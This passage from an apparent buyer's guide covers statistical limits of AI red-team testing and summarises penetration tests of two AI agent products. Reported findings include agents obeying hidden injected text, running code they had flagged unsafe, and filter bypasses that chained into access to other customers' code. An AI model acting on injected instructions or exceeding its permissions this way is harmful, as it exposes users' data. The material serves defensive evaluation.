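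Testing quickly becomes impractical as the claimed rate falls. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that supporting a claim of less than 0.01% takes nearly 30,000 clean trials. A company that needs a rate that low would do better to remove the assistant's ability to send data outside, and then test that restriction as a boundary.

### Why 300 emails may not be 300 trials

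The bounds above assume that each trial gives new information. Suppose the tester writes 30 attacks and makes ten versions of each by changing names and wording. If the assistant resists one version, it will probably resist the other nine, so the 300 emails provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated attacks would.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ measures how alike their results are. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 emails then count as about 158 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If all ten versions always have the same result, the emails count as only 30 trials and the bound is nearly 10%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence directly for the final figure.

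The problem affects real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test was about three times the simple estimate once he accounted for questions that shared a passage. Tools that run each attack several times can add to the confusion. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used garak to run 35 probes three times each on every model. The repeats help measure chance variation in the model's answers, but they don't add new attacks.

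An adaptive tester's attempts are even less independent, because each one builds on the last. By Kaur's reasoning, an expert who makes 100 connected attempts has completed one trial. The company's plan, with three testers making 500 attempts each, provides three trials, not 1,500. If none of the testers succeeds, that is useful evidence, but three trials are too few to establish a low failure rate with the 3/n rule.

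How useful a failed attack is as evidence depends on the tester's skill. Suppose, to use Kaur's illustrative figures, that a tester breaks 90% of weak products and 10% of strong ones. This tester is nine times as likely to fail against a strong product as against a weak one. If the tester instead breaks 85% of strong products, failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a strong product, so it is weak evidence that the product is strong. A company can get some idea of a tester's skill by first having them attack a copy of the assistant with its protections turned off. If they can't break that copy either, their failure against the real product is very weak evidence that it is secure.

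The same care applies when the company compares the product as shipped with the product as configured. Miller recommends testing both with the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt, which removes some of the chance variation. With a separate set of prompts for each configuration, reliably detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 3,700 prompts per configuration, according to Kaur.

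A test result applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample, however large the sample is. If all 300 attacks were in the body of an email, the 1% bound does not apply to text in a calendar invitation or to a kind of attack invented after the test.

### What two penetration tests found

A penetration tester can look for weaknesses that a list of attacks would miss. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, IBM Research, May 2026) describes two tests the researchers ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agents.

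The first product helped developers fix problems reported on GitHub. The team tested attacks by a user who could only report problems and by one who could change a project's code. The attacks targeted the projects and the servers that ran the agent. The product's developers gave the team the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack so that production systems stayed safe. The team says this access saved time but was not essential.

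The second product let users build and publish their own agents. Eykholt and colleagues tested whether an attacker with an ordinary user's access could get further into the hosting system than the product was meant to allow. They don't say what inside information they had for this test.

They report that many vulnerabilities in AI agents are of long-known types, but they do not count how many of their own findings were ordinary software flaws. The table sorts the main weaknesses by whether they could also occur in software without a language model.

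| Product | Weakness | Ordinary software flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub assistant | It believed invented error reports when they conflicted with the code | No |
| GitHub assistant | It followed hidden text that human reviewers couldn't see | No |
| GitHub assistant | Its command filter let some permitted commands start forbidden ones | Yes |
| GitHub assistant | Its container could reach outside servers and stored copies of other projects | Yes |
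| Agent builder | Its model ran code after identifying it as potentially unsafe | No |
| Agent builder | A debugging page ran users' code without the model's involvement | Yes |
| Agent builder | Its container had unrestricted outgoing network access | Yes |
| Agent builder | Its container held certificates and details of internal systems | Yes |
| Agent builder | Data survived from one container to the next | Yes |

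On this grouping, six of the nine findings are ordinary flaws. Someone else might divide the findings differently, and two products are too few to show what is typical. But a tester who sent only hostile prompts to the email assistant could miss most flaws of this kind, so the company should also have someone examine its servers, permissions and stored data.

The two kinds of flaw were most serious together. In the GitHub assistant, hidden text could make the model run a command, the weak filter let the command through, and the poorly isolated container then gave the attacker access to other customers' code.

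The developers' explanations suggest further questions for an auditor. Users could not consent to instructions they couldn't see, yet the GitHub assistant's team argued that users who ask the agent to review a report "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The developers had also relied on existing monitoring, which raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service. When testing the email assistant, the company should check whether its security staff receive an alert when the dummy data leaves.

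Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, narrow permissions for each task, checks on the agent's inputs and outputs, and logs of its decisions. They also reviewed OpenClaw and found that its permission rules apply at several levels, with a complicated order of precedence. A settings page may give the wrong impression of what an agent can do, so the tester should try the forbidden action as well as read the rule.

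### What to put in the contract

A successful test covers one version on one date, so the company should negotiate terms that keep the evidence current:

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The claim | The rewritten statement as a warranty, including the version, settings and maximum rate |
| Evidence | For each security claim, the number of trials and successes, the type of attack, the date and the tester |
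| Test rights | Permission for the company or an outside tester to test every version, and to share the results with auditors and insurers |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of a new model, filter, permission or default setting |
| Retests | A fixed date at least once a year, and another test after each major change |
| Failure | A deadline for repairs, and a right to cancel with a refund if the vendor misses it |

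Vendors can reasonably object to long notice periods, because they sometimes have to replace a model quickly to stop an attack. The contract could allow urgent changes with same-day notice, followed by a retest. Repeating the attacks from the first test shows whether the new version handles any of them worse than the old one did. The tester should also add new attacks each time, since the vendor may have trained the model on the old ones.

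Buyers may need to be most persistent about the evidence term. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur also proposes a reporting template that a buyer can attach to the contract. It covers what counts as a trial, how many answers the tester sampled for each prompt, how closely related the prompts were, and whether the tester had shown that the method works on a vulnerable model.

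Neelou and colleagues suggest that buyers require "documented and tested sandboxing" before purchasing any agent that uses tools. In their scores, basic sandboxing reduces the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and stronger isolation by a factor of about six. They derived these factors from documents and their own formula, so the factors are a reason to ask for a sandbox test but don't measure what a sandbox prevents.

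### What a small buyer can check

A small firm may have no test team and little chance of changing a large vendor's contract. It can still learn quite a lot in an afternoon with a trial account and invented emails:

- Write down the plan and the default settings, and look for protections that cost extra or are off.
- Ask the assistant to send a message to a colleague, and see whether it requests approval first.
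- If the vendor's terms allow it, email the test mailbox a harmless instruction, such as a request to begin the summary with a particular word.
- Read the documentation for administrators as well as the product page.
- Ask the vendor which version it tested, how many attacks it tried, how many succeeded and who ran the test.

If the assistant follows the harmless instruction in a stranger's email, the firm should not rely on the model to protect its data. If it ignores the instruction, the firm has learned very little, because one trial can't rule out even a high failure rate.

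For a quick first assessment, Neelou and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent uses tools to carry out actions and whether it does so inside a sandbox. For the email assistant, the firm should also ask whether the sandbox covers sending mail or only running code. If the vendor can't answer, the firm can turn off automatic sending, leave the file folder disconnected and use the assistant only to draft replies that an employee reads before sending.
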